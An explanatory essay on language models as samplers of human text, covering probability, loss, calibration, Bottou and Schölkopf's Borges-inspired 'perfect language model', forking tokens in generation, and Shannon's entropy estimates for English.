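# Language models as samplers of plausible human text

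## Text as a probability distribution

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every text it could write. It can write by drawing texts at random according to these probabilities, so that probable texts come up more often than improbable ones. Engineers fit the probabilities to very large collections of existing writing, so the output of a well-fitted model tends to resemble what people write. ChatGPT and similar assistants started out as models of this kind. How closely the output resembles human writing, and exactly what it should resemble, are questions about probability distributions.

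### Tokens and the chain rule

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. A vocabulary holds roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. The words "In the kingdom of the blind, the" become 818, 262, 13239, 286, 262, 7770, 11, 262, where 262 is "the" and 11 is the comma. In the continuation "one-eyed man is king", the word "one-eyed" takes up three tokens.

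A text can be split into tokens in many ways, and the number grows exponentially with the text's length. The tokenizer that prepares the training text always picks the same split for a given text. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) reports that this standard split carries almost all of the probability that a model gives to a text, so for most purposes a text can be treated as a single list of tokens.

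A probability distribution over texts gives each finite list of tokens a number between 0 and 1, and all the numbers add up to 1. Nobody can write these numbers down one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens, as Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, calculates. The chain rule of probability gets around this. It breaks the probability of a whole text into a product of next-token probabilities:

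Pr(w₁ w₂ … w_T) = Pr(w₁) × Pr(w₂ | w₁) × … × Pr(w_T | w₁ … w_{T−1}) × Pr(end | w₁ … w_T)

The bar means "given". A model only needs to compute, from any beginning, a list of 50,000 probabilities for the next token. Each beginning has its own list, which a neural network computes when that beginning comes up. A hundred lists are enough to compute the probability of one text of a hundred tokens. Aboulalaâ overstates this in writing that they determine the probability of every text of that length.

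The last factor in the product is the probability of the end-of-text token, which marks where a text stops. If a model can go on forever without producing this token, the probabilities of all finite texts may not add up to 1. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a model that has only two letters. At each step the model writes "a" with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1, and otherwise writes "b"; after one "b" it writes "b" forever. Its finite texts have total probability 0.1 + 0.07 + 0.049 + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.7), or one third. The other two thirds go to sequences that never end. The paper also proves that transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, cannot lose probability in this way.

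### One draw from a vocabulary of four words

Take a vocabulary of four words, "rain", "snow", "fell" and "again", plus the end token. To keep the model small, let the next token depend only on the last word. (A real model takes account of thousands of earlier tokens.) Five rows then describe it completely:

| Last word | rain | snow | fell | again | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
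| rain | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| snow | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| fell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| again | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

To draw a text, we lay the probabilities of the top row end to end on a line of length 1 and pick a random point on it. "Rain" occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.6 and "snow" the rest. If the random number is 0.35, the text begins with "rain". In the row for "rain", a second random number of 0.52 lands on "fell". Next, 0.21 lands on "again" in the row for "fell", and 0.64 lands on the end token in the row for "again", so the text is "rain fell again". Its probability is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.1296, so about 13 in 100 draws produce this text.

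Each step of this procedure uses only the probabilities for the next token. The completed text is still an exact draw from the distribution over whole texts, because the chain rule gives a text's probability as the product of the same probabilities used to draw each token. Other ways of picking the next token, known as decoding rules, generally do not produce exact draws from this distribution.

The support of a distribution is the set of texts with nonzero probability. "Snow fell again again" is in the support of the toy model and "fell rain" is not. The final step in a real model gives every token a positive probability, so the support contains every finite string of tokens, including gibberish. A text's plausibility therefore has to be reflected in the size of its probability.

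### The target, the corpus and the model

Treating text as a probability distribution involves three different distributions, and Aboulalaâ complains that accounts written for machine learning tend to use P for all of them. Giving each distribution its own letter makes them easier to tell apart.

P is the target distribution, the probabilities that the model is meant to match. Nobody has it in written form. C is the corpus distribution, which gives each text a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. Q is the model distribution, the probabilities that the trained network computes. The task is to use the corpus, which consists of samples from P, to find a Q that is close to P. Statisticians call this density estimation.

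Training is needed even though C is already known, because C gives zero probability to every text outside the corpus, including anything new that a person might write tomorrow. Suppose the table above were P, and a corpus of ten texts drawn from it contained "rain fell" four times, "snow fell" three times, and "rain", "snow" and "rain fell again" once each. The text "snow fell again" has probability 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.077, under P, but zero under C because it is not in the corpus. Drawing from C means reprinting a random text from the corpus. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a system that does this makes no errors if its corpus has none, but still fails at density estimation.

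More data does not solve this problem, because the possible texts outnumber those in any corpus by hundreds of orders of magnitude. A neural network does better because it represents similar beginnings by similar lists of numbers, so what it learns from "rain fell" also applies to "snow fell".

### Loss, entropy and divergence

To fit Q, engineers need a measure of how badly it does on real text. For a text x the standard measure is −log₂ Q(x), in bits. A text with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits, and a text with probability 1 costs nothing. In the toy model "rain fell again" costs 2.95 bits, or 0.74 bits for each of its four tokens (the end token counts). The average of this cost over texts drawn from P is the cross-entropy, and training uses it as the loss, the quantity to bring down:

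H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x)

The sum runs over all texts. If Q happens to equal P, the loss is H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), which is the entropy of P. It measures how unpredictable the source is in itself. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the extra loss from using Q where P is true:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

Since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, the three quantities fit together exactly:

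loss = H(P, Q) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

A biased coin illustrates the identity. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and the model is a guess at that probability. The coin's entropy is 0.469 bits per toss, regardless of the guess.

| Model's probability of heads | Loss (bits) | Entropy of P | KL(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.8 | 0.522 | 0.469 | 0.053 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
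| 0.99 | 0.677 | 0.469 | 0.208 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.469 | infinite |

A model that assigns tails zero probability incurs infinite log loss the first time tails comes up. The reprinting machine C does the same on new text. KL divergence is also not symmetric. Exchanging the two distributions gives a divergence of only 0.15 bits for the same heads-only model and coin.

The direction of KL divergence used in training penalizes a model heavily for giving too little probability to real text, and much less for giving probability to texts that never occur. The second error still matters because probabilities sum to 1, so it leaves less for real texts. But if a model puts a tenth of its probability on gibberish and divides the rest among real texts in the correct proportions, the penalty is only 0.15 bits per text, however long the texts are.

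Real models waste more than that. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, looked at token lists that cannot occur in training data, such as "th" followed by "e" where the standard split has the single token "the". If a share Z of a model's probability lies on lists that can occur, then removing the rest lowers the loss by exactly −log₂ Z bits. For the smallest GPT-2, on a standard collection of newspaper text, the loss went from 201.0 to 199.1 bits per string. A gain of 1.9 bits puts Z at about 0.27. By that estimate nearly three quarters of GPT-2's draws contained at least one impossible split, at a cost of under 1% of the loss. GPT-2's draws run long, and one odd split anywhere is enough to spoil a draw, so the figure does not mean that most of its tokens are wrong. It does mean that a low loss is weak evidence about where the rest of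 the probability lies. (Other measures of distance treat this differently, among them total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of texts.)

### Why the lowest loss belongs to the target

The entropy H(P) does not depend on the model, so lowering the loss means lowering KL(P‖Q). KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if Q(x) = P(x) for every text. This follows from the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, which holds for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. If we substitute t = Q(x)/P(x), multiply by P(x), and sum over all texts with P(x) > 0, the left side becomes −KL(P‖Q), up to a constant factor for the base of the logarithm. The right side becomes the sum of Q(x) minus the sum of P(x), which is at most 1 − 1 = 0.

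Training on this loss is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a distribution to data. The likelihood of a corpus is the probability that Q would produce exactly these texts in independent draws, Q(x₁) × Q(x₂) × … × Q(x_N). The average loss on the corpus is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, divided by N, so maximising the likelihood minimises the loss. Independence is a rough idealisation. Aboulalaâ describes how training pipelines join documents into one stream and cut it into blocks of, say, 4,096 tokens, so neighbouring blocks often come from the same article.

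But engineers average the loss over a finite corpus, so the average is H(C) + KL(C‖Q), which is lowest at Q = C, a model that only reprints the corpus. C approaches P, and the minimum moves to Q = P, only as the corpus grows without limit. Developers therefore also measure the loss on held-out text, which the model has not trained on and where Q = C would have infinite loss. Held-out loss estimates H(P, Q), but because H(P) is unknown, developers can't tell how much of the loss is entropy and how much is divergence.

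No one expects training to reach Q = P. Kalai and colleagues note that a perfect match would take a prohibitive amount of data. P also almost certainly lies outside the set of distributions that a given network can represent, so training can at best find the nearest distribution in that set, and it may not get that close.

### Calibration and temperature

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and the same holds for every other stated probability. Calibration is much weaker than Q = P, because a forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but nearly useless.

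Models with low loss tend to be well calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model gives its top answers a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from those answers would lower its loss, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. They tested the idea in over 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. Nearly all models trained only on text prediction, including small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. On mathematics problems, such models became underconfident if they reasoned step by step first.

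Aboulalaâ warns that the calibrated probability is the probability that a token comes next, not that a statement is true. The warning is right in general, but on trivia the two probably coincide often, because people who answer trivia questions in writing usually answer correctly.

Temperature (T) is a setting that changes next-token probabilities before sampling. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. After "fell", the toy model gives 0.3 to "again" and 0.7 to the end token. These become about 0.16 and 0.84 at T = 0.5, and about 0.40 and 0.60 at T = 2. The output is a sample from Q only when T = 1.

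### Base models, post-training and the choice of target

A base model is trained only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it further on chosen answers, on comparisons between better and worse answers, and on rewards for answers that succeed. This training no longer aims to match P, and calibration tends to get worse. In experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, many post-trained models were miscalibrated, typically because they were overconfident.

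The two stages overlap more than their definitions suggest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step in the making of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The base models were first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the web and scientific papers. They were then trained on 100 billion tokens selected to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and the developers included instructions and worked reasoning in this data to prepare the models for post-training. Finally, the developers trained the models on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to accustom them to long documents.

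Researchers define P for such a model in different ways. Aboulalaâ defines it as the distribution of a passage picked at random from all the text ever produced in a language. Kalai and colleagues take it to be the distribution that the training data came from, which for Olmo 3 reflects the developers' preference for mathematics and code. Léon Bottou and Bernhard Schölkopf start from all texts that a human could read and at least superficially comprehend, whether or not anyone has written them. The same page has different probabilities under these definitions, and a model can be close to one distribution and far from another. The claim that a model approximates P therefore can't be true or false until P is specified.

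## The perfect language model of Bottou and Schölkopf

The definition of P that starts from comprehensible texts comes from a thought experiment by the machine learning researchers Bottou and Schölkopf (2023). Their paper, *Borges and AI*, explains language models through the stories of the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges. They began the work in mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT came out, because people seemed unable to think about the technology without the myths of science fiction.

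### The paper tape

Bottou and Schölkopf imagine a collection of all comprehensible texts, written and unwritten, including books, dialogues, prayers, web pages and computer programs in every language. An apparatus scans a paper tape carrying the first few words of a text, picks at random one of the places in the collection where exactly these words occur, and prints the word that follows there on the tape. It then repeats the process with the longer tape, and may pick a place in a different text. They call this a perfect language model. To turn it into a chatbot, they add a special word that works like the "send" button of a messaging program and hands the tape over to the user.

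Picking afresh at every word seems to let the apparatus mix texts, starting a sentence from one and finishing it from another. In fact it makes no difference. Suppose for the moment that the collection is finite, and write N(s) for the number of places where the string s occurs. (Where a text stops after s, the end token counts as the next word.) With s on the tape, the apparatus prints the word w with probability N(sw)/N(s). By the chain rule, the probability that it prints w₁, w₂ and w₃ in turn is

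N(sw₁)/N(s) × N(sw₁w₂)/N(sw₁) × N(sw₁w₂w₃)/N(sw₁w₂) = N(sw₁w₂w₃)/N(s)

because each numerator cancels the next denominator. Now take a simpler machine that picks one place where s occurs and copies the next three words from it. It prints w₁w₂w₃ if the place is one of the N(sw₁w₂w₃) where these words follow s, so its probability is also N(sw₁w₂w₃)/N(s). The cancelling works for any number of words, and no test of the output could tell the two machines apart.

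This result depends on matching the whole tape. Claude Shannon's 1948 procedure searched a book for only the last letter or word, so it could jump between passages and produce strings that were not in the book.

### A finite library

With a finite library, the apparatus only copies text from it and is no better than drawing from the corpus distribution C. If a user types a sentence that isn't in the library, the apparatus finds no match and has nothing to print.

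A much larger library has the same problem. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, built a searchable index of the Pile, a training collection of 334 billion tokens of web text, books, code and email. When they looked up text that people had written after the Pile was complete, 98% of the ten-token strings in that text did not occur in the Pile. The longest string ending at each token that did occur in the Pile averaged 4.74 tokens. An apparatus with the Pile as its library would usually fail on a new sentence from a user.

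If the tape began with a phrase that the Pile contains, the apparatus could continue, but the number of matching places would shrink with every word. Merrill and colleagues assume that nine in ten tokens carry at least 1.8 bits of uncertainty each. At that rate, each token cuts the number of matches to about a third, so 334 billion places shrink to one after about 24 tokens. The apparatus then copies that one document to its end. Boilerplate is an exception, since the opening of one software licence occurs 45,000 times in the Pile.

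Trained networks behave differently. In Pythia-12B's output, 93% of ten-token strings were not in its training data, the Pile, although the model also copied some long passages.

This is why the collection has to go far beyond what people have written. Bottou and Schölkopf compare it to the number π, which a computer can approximate and we can think about without writing down all its digits. They suggest that the collection's structure lets a network approximate it. Changing a word, a tense, the tone or the names of the characters turns one plausible text into another. The linguist Zellig Harris argued that a small number of basic forms and such transformations could generate all English sentences. On this view, a network discovers forms and transformations in real texts during training and can then apply them to produce texts that nobody has written. Bottou and Schölkopf offer this as a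 way to understand training and report no experiment on it.

### Where the probabilities come from

A larger collection solves the copying problem, but the collection is infinite, since any story can go on for another sentence. This makes it impossible to pick a text uniformly at random. Suppose every text had the same probability p. If p is greater than zero, any set of more than 1/p texts has a total probability above 1, which is impossible. If p is zero, we can list the texts in order of length and add up their probabilities, but the total is 0 instead of 1. The same argument rules out a uniform pick among the places that match the tape, because infinitely many texts contain the same words.

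Limiting the length of texts makes a uniform pick possible, but most picks would be close to the maximum length. If the number of plausible texts doubles with each extra character, about half of all plausible texts of up to a million characters have exactly a million. The apparatus would almost never produce a short letter, and raising the limit would make one even rarer.

So "plausible" fixes the support of P but no probabilities. There are at least three ways to supply them:

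- Written frequency weights each text by how often people write it.
- Counterfactual frequency weights it by how often people would write it across a range of other circumstances, such as different events or a different literary history.
- Acceptability weights it by how many readers find that it makes sense.

A toy collection with invented numbers shows how far these can diverge. Suppose the tape reads "That night the" and the only continuations in the collection are "moon rose", "moons rose" and "moom rose". The last belongs in the collection because a reader still understands it despite the typing error. Out of 100 times that people wrote one of these sentences, they wrote "moon" 98 times, "moom" twice and "moons" never.

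For counterfactual frequency, suppose there are five equally likely histories. Four are like ours, and in the fifth, stories about other planets are popular and the counts are 48 for "moon", 50 for "moons" and 2 for "moom". For acceptability, suppose that 100% of readers accept "moon", 90% accept "moons" and 10% accept "moom". Dividing each percentage by their sum gives the probabilities.

| Next word | Written frequency | Counterfactual frequency | Acceptability |
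|---|---|---|---|
| moon | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| moons | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| moom | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

If a text's probability is literally how often people have written it, the library is finite again, because people have produced only finitely many texts and all others get probability zero. Aboulalaâ's definition of P has this defect because it covers only text already produced.

Counterfactual frequency avoids this problem by treating existing texts as a sample from a larger population, as density estimation also requires. But someone has to decide which other circumstances count and how much, and no data settle that. Corpus linguists face a related difficulty. In *How Random is a Corpus?*, Evert (2006) uses a library metaphor to argue that the randomness in corpus statistics comes from the selection of the corpus, and concedes that real corpora do not fully meet the assumptions of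 random sampling.

If more than half of readers accept each of infinitely many texts, the acceptability scores add up to infinity, so dividing by their total cannot turn them into probabilities. This division does work for the next word, because the vocabulary is finite, and the chain rule can then build up probabilities for whole texts. Bottou leaned towards acceptability in a later talk, *The Fiction Machine* (2024), where he asked for a continuation that "makes sense to a meaningful fraction of the readers". A text still either passes or fails this test, so the test again gives a support without probabilities. The talk's abstract lists a more rigorous definition of the machine among the open questions.

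Models fitted to written text do not simply learn acceptability. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, describe a writer who first chooses a message m and then puts it into words, either grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is then

Pr(s) = Σ Pr(s | m, g) × Pr(g | m) × Pr(m)

where the sum runs over all messages and both values of g. A correct sentence with a rare message can be less probable than a faulty sentence with a common one. GPT-2 gave "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth rarely write about several moons.

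Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. When both sentences in a pair had nearly the same message, the difference in log-probability correlated with the difference in human acceptability ratings. Across unrelated sentences, probability was a poor predictor of grammaticality.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports the same poor separation. Probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal states, did better, and their scores correlated only moderately with log-probability. The networks therefore seem to represent grammaticality to some extent, but their probabilities for whole strings also depend on how common the message is.

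### The Library of Babel

Borges imagined a different collection in "The Library of Babel" (1941), a story about a library that holds every possible book of a fixed size. Each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with about 80 characters to a line, or 1,312,000 characters in all. The alphabet has 25 symbols, including the space, the comma and the full stop. The number of books is

25^1,312,000 ≈ 10^1,834,097

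The idea of a universal library is older than Borges's story. *The Infinite Index* (2022) describes one imagined by the German writer Kurd Laßwitz, in which each book has a million characters drawn from 100 symbols, giving 10^2,000,000 books. Borges traced the idea back to Aristotle and Cicero.

The entropy rate of written language, h bits per character, gives an estimate of how many of Borges's books are readable. A typical text of n characters, meaning one whose log-probability per character is close to the average, has a probability of about 2^(−hn). Typical texts together hold nearly all the probability, so there are about 2^(hn) of them. Shannon's experiments put h at roughly one bit for English. With h = 1 and 1,312,000 characters per book, there are about 2^1,312,000, or 10^394,951, readable books, which is one in every 10^1,439,146 books in the library.

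| Bits per character | Readable books | Share of the Library |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10^236,971 | 10^−1,597,126 |
| 1.0 | 10^394,951 | 10^−1,439,146 |
| 1.5 | 10^592,427 | 10^−1,241,670 |
| 2.0 | 10^789,903 | 10^−1,044,195 |

Increasing h by a tenth of a bit multiplies the estimated number of readable books by 10^39,495. The estimate leaves out books that people could read but would hardly ever write. If acceptability is the test, the true number is larger, though it is hard to say by how much.

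The Library is simpler than the collection of plausible texts in that it is finite, so we can pick a book uniformly at random. Suppose we run the apparatus on the Library, with the tape holding the first k symbols of a book. For each of the 25 symbols, exactly 25^(1,312,000 − k − 1) books begin with the tape's contents followed by that symbol. Each symbol therefore has probability 1/25 whatever the tape contains, and the apparatus prints random symbols even if the tape holds half of a detective story.

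A library of everything carries almost no information, because one sentence is enough to describe it. Picking out one book takes log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits per character, or about 6.1 million bits, so a book's catalogue number is as long as the book itself. *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) uses the Library to defend theories in which a learner starts with infinitely many possible grammars. Such a theory can be simpler than one with a single built-in grammar, because describing a whole set can take fewer words than describing one of its members.

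At one bit per character, picking out one of the readable books takes only 1.3 million bits. Learning that a book is readable gives us the difference, 4.8 million bits of information, and a good language model has to supply most of it. *The Infinite Index* accordingly treats generative models as a search engine for the Library of Babel. The prompt is the query, and the document returned is very likely to be related to it.

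### Narrative necessity

The books in Borges's Library have no names, and for every true catalogue there are thousands of false ones. According to Bottou and Schölkopf, someone who explores the plausible texts by typing the first words of one is in much the same position. They conclude that "neither truth nor intention matters to the operation of the machine, only narrative necessity." They use "narrative necessity" to mean the constraints that the words already on the tape place on the words that follow.

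The claim follows because the apparatus uses only the tape and the collection. A text belongs to the collection if people can comprehend it, and a false text can be as easy to comprehend as a true one. After an opening about Sherlock Holmes, "Baker Street" is a good continuation even though no such detective lived there. "Juliet" may be Shakespeare's heroine or a neighbour who loves cats, depending on the rest of the tape. Intention is missing too. The apparatus matches all the words on the tape in the same way, whether a user typed them or earlier random picks supplied them, although the people who wrote the matching texts presumably did have intentions. Bottou and Schölkopf therefore prefer to call a model's false statements confabulations rather than hallucinations.

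But much of what people write is about the world, and a model can't predict such text well without a good deal of information about the world. If the tape holds the heading of a railway timetable and the names of the stations, the next entry is almost certainly the real departure time, because printers copy it from the schedule. A model that can narrow the time only to the hour has to spread its probability evenly over 60 minutes, so its loss is log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits, for each entry. The loss is almost zero for a model that has learned the schedule.

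The formula of Hu and colleagues expresses the same point in general terms. It includes Pr(m), the probability that someone wants to express a given message, and Pr(m) depends on what the world is like. Nakkiran and colleagues also found well-calibrated answers to trivia questions, which would be hard to explain if an answer's probability were unrelated to its truth.

Bottou and Schölkopf concede part of this. They accept that the machine must know what makes sense in the world of the developing story, which they call a kind of knowledge distinct from truth. They also write that the story borrows facts from the training data, which are "not always true", and fills the gaps with inventions, which are "not always false". In a later article, *The Fiction Machine* (2025), they go further and argue that we need fiction to understand facts. To understand a historical battle, we have to imagine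 what would have happened if the general had decided otherwise or the weather had been better. We answer such questions partly from what we have read about other battles, including fictional ones.

The concession is larger than it looks, because the world of the story in a news report or a textbook is our own, and knowing what makes sense there requires knowing facts. Even novels rely on many real facts. The essay here cites the philosopher David Lewis, who argued in 1978 that much of what is true in the real world also holds in a fiction unless the text overrides it.

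How far the original claim holds depends on where the probabilities come from. If they reflect what readers find acceptable, a wrong departure time is as good as the right one, because a reader without the schedule finds both equally sensible. If they reflect how often people write something, the right time is far more probable, and truth affects the output because people tend to write the right time. Engineers fit real models to text that people wrote, so the objection applies strongly to them. These models can still be unreliable, because some errors are also common in what people write.

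### Text as a branching tree

Borges's "The Garden of Forking Paths" (1941) describes a novel in which every possible outcome of each event occurs, and each leads to further branches. Bottou and Schölkopf compare their collection to this novel. Each word on the tape rules out some continuations and leads to infinitely many others. A user can rewind the tape and let the apparatus choose again.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, had already built a writing tool on a similar idea. It used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to sample several continuations of a passage and then continue each one, so that the story grew into a tree. They call the tree a multiverse and distinguish two kinds of openness in it. Dynamic multiplicity means that the same situation can develop in different ways, as when a hero may or may not escape. Interpretational multiplicity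 means that the text so far leaves the situation itself unclear, as when a mysterious mentor could be good or evil. The tape has both kinds, since the matching texts can differ in their endings and in the unstated facts behind their openings.

Branching at every token would be wasteful, because at some points GPT-3 gave more than 99% of the probability to a single token, and forcing a different one made the text incoherent. Reynolds and McDonell therefore suggest an adaptive rule, in which the tool samples distinct tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. This creates more branches where the probability is spread over more tokens. Five people tested the tool and wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages of stories with it. That is encouraging for writers, but it does not show which points in a text really have several plausible continuations.

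In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this. They call a token a forking token if replacing it with another probable token leads to a very different outcome. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote an answer by taking the most probable token at every step. The researchers then went back to each position and considered up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%. They sampled 30 continuations for each token, and a second model, Gemini Flash, extracted the final answers. Weighting these answers by the token probabilities gave a distribution over final answers at every position.

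They used a statistical test to look for change points, where the distribution over final answers shifts abruptly along the original path. They also estimated the survival rate, which is the probability that random sampling would reach the end without choosing a token that changes the outcome drastically. The cutoff for a drastic change was a distance of 0.6. For comparison, a shift from 50:50 to 85:15 between two answers has a distance just under 0.5. Each task had 30 items, and one item took about a million tokens and cost about two dollars.

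| Task | Items with a change point | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through flips (CoinFlip) | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names (LastLetter) | 63% | 0.30 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics, free answer (GSM8k) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
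| Stories with one of two given endings (StoryCloze) | 7% | 0.27 |

One HotpotQA question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable until token 34. There GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia", and nearly all the probability shifted to Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. By the end, the model's confidence in this wrong answer was close to 100%, although at the first token it had only about 40% confidence in any answer. Some forks occurred at less obvious tokens, such as an opening parenthesis in a mathematics problem.

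The two measures can disagree because change points concern the path the model took, while the survival rate concerns the alternatives. CoinFlip had no change points, but its survival rate was only 0.20. With 30 items per task, small differences between the rows mean little. The share for stories may also be low because the experiment recorded only which of the two endings each story reached.

Thirty continuations is also a small sample. A proportion estimated from 30 draws has a standard error of up to nine percentage points, so some of the apparent jumps could be noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with up to 1,000 continuations per token for two smaller models. The curves became smooth almost everywhere, but a few sharp forks remained. The noise fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as it should if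 the draws are independent. This suggests that forks are real, but that generation looked rather chaotic in the earlier study partly because of sampling noise. The follow-up covered only multiple-choice questions and models with eight billion parameters.

Forks also differ from positions where the next token is uncertain. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that methods based on uncertainty often flag places where the candidates mean the same thing, such as "company" and "company's". Reynolds and McDonell's adaptive branching rule would presumably waste branches there too. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), 83% of the forking points on a set of competition mathematics problems fell within or right after a key reasoning step.

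Function words and punctuation can matter as well. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows three school mathematics problems in which a small Llama model went wrong after choosing a comma, a full stop or "The". In each case the continuation left out part of the problem, such as the host of a birthday party when counting the guests. Three examples don't show how common such cases are.

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that models and people handle forks differently. A person who meant "hotel" but said "Billy woke up in a hole" would probably correct the slip and continue the hotel story, whereas a model might go on to write about a hole. They take this as a possible sign that people plan what they say, while the direction of a model's text is settled as it is generated.

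Resampling alone can't show whether a model had a plan. Suppose one machine chooses a complete text in advance and copies it onto the paper tape, while another picks afresh at every word. Both have the same output distribution. If we stop either machine after "hole", replace that word with "hotel" and let it choose again among the matching texts, the story changes in the same way. Forks can therefore occur in a perfect sampler of human text.

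## Shannon's guessing game and the lowest possible loss

No language model can have a loss below the entropy of its target distribution. The mathematician Claude Shannon made the first estimates of this entropy for English, decades before anyone could train a neural network on text.

### Copying letters out of a book

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted to show that a random process can resemble a language. In his method, someone opens a book at random and writes down a letter, then turns to another page, reads until that letter appears, and copies the letter after it. They then look for the new letter on a third page, and so on. This samples each letter from those that follow the previous one in English, without computing their frequencies. The apparatus of Bottou and Schölkopf works the same way, except that it matches everything written so far rather than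 only the last letter.

Shannon produced six samples with an alphabet of 26 letters and the space. He used random numbers for the first two and books for the others.

| What each choice takes into account | Part of the sample |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all 27 symbols equally likely) | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ |
| How common each letter is | RGWR NMIELWIS EU LL |
| The previous letter | ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE |
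| The previous two letters | WHEY CRATICT FROURE BIRS |
| How common each word is | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD |
| The previous word | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

Shannon noticed that each sample reads reasonably well over about twice the range that the procedure takes into account. In the last sample, the ten words "attack on an English writer that the character of this" could come from a real sentence.

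He stopped there because the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage". His own later figures show how fast it grows. A letter carries 4.03 bits on average if you know nothing before it, 3.32 bits if you know the previous letter, and 3.1 bits if you know the previous two. To copy a single letter, you therefore have to read about 2^4.03 = 16 letters to find a typical letter, 163 to find a typical pair, or 1,400 to find a typical triple. The growth slows for longer strings because later letters are easier to predict, but even at one bit for each later letter, every extra letter doubles the reading. Matching 40 letters, or seven to eight words, would take about 190 trillion letters of text, well over a hundred times as much as the Pile contains.

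### About 2^(HN) equally likely texts

The count of readable books in the Library of Babel relied on another result from the same paper. Let H be the entropy per symbol and N the length of a text. If a source draws its symbols independently, a long text contains symbol i about pᵢN times, so its probability is about

p₁^(p₁N) × p₂^(p₂N) × … = 2^(−HN)

because the logarithm of the left side is N Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, or −HN. Nearly every long text from the source has a probability close to this, which is why there are about 2^(HN) of them. Shannon proved that the result also holds when each symbol depends on earlier ones.

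A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.469 bits per toss. A typical series of 1,000 tosses has about 900 heads, and there are about 2^469 such series among the 2^1000 possible ones. The most probable series is 1,000 heads in a row. Its probability, 2^(−152), is far higher than that of any one typical series, but there are so many typical series that in practice we always see one of them instead.

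Ordinary series are "equally likely" only in a loose sense. The number of heads commonly varies by nine or ten in either direction, and each tail that becomes a head makes the series nine times as probable, so two ordinary series can differ in probability by a factor of a billion. The logarithm of the probability divided by the length is approximately the same for both.

The proof also assumes that every long text from the source has the same statistics. Shannon contrasts such a source with a mixed source, which picks one of several sources at the start and then stays with it. Written English is surely closer to a mixed source, since a text usually stays in the genre it starts in. Its H is an average over different kinds of text and depends on how much of each kind we include.

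### A reader in place of a table

Shannon first estimated the entropy of English at about 2.3 bits per letter, counting only regularities that span up to eight letters. Counting longer ones would have required frequency tables for longer strings, but the published tables stopped at three letters. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used a human reader instead, since anyone who speaks a language has enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics.

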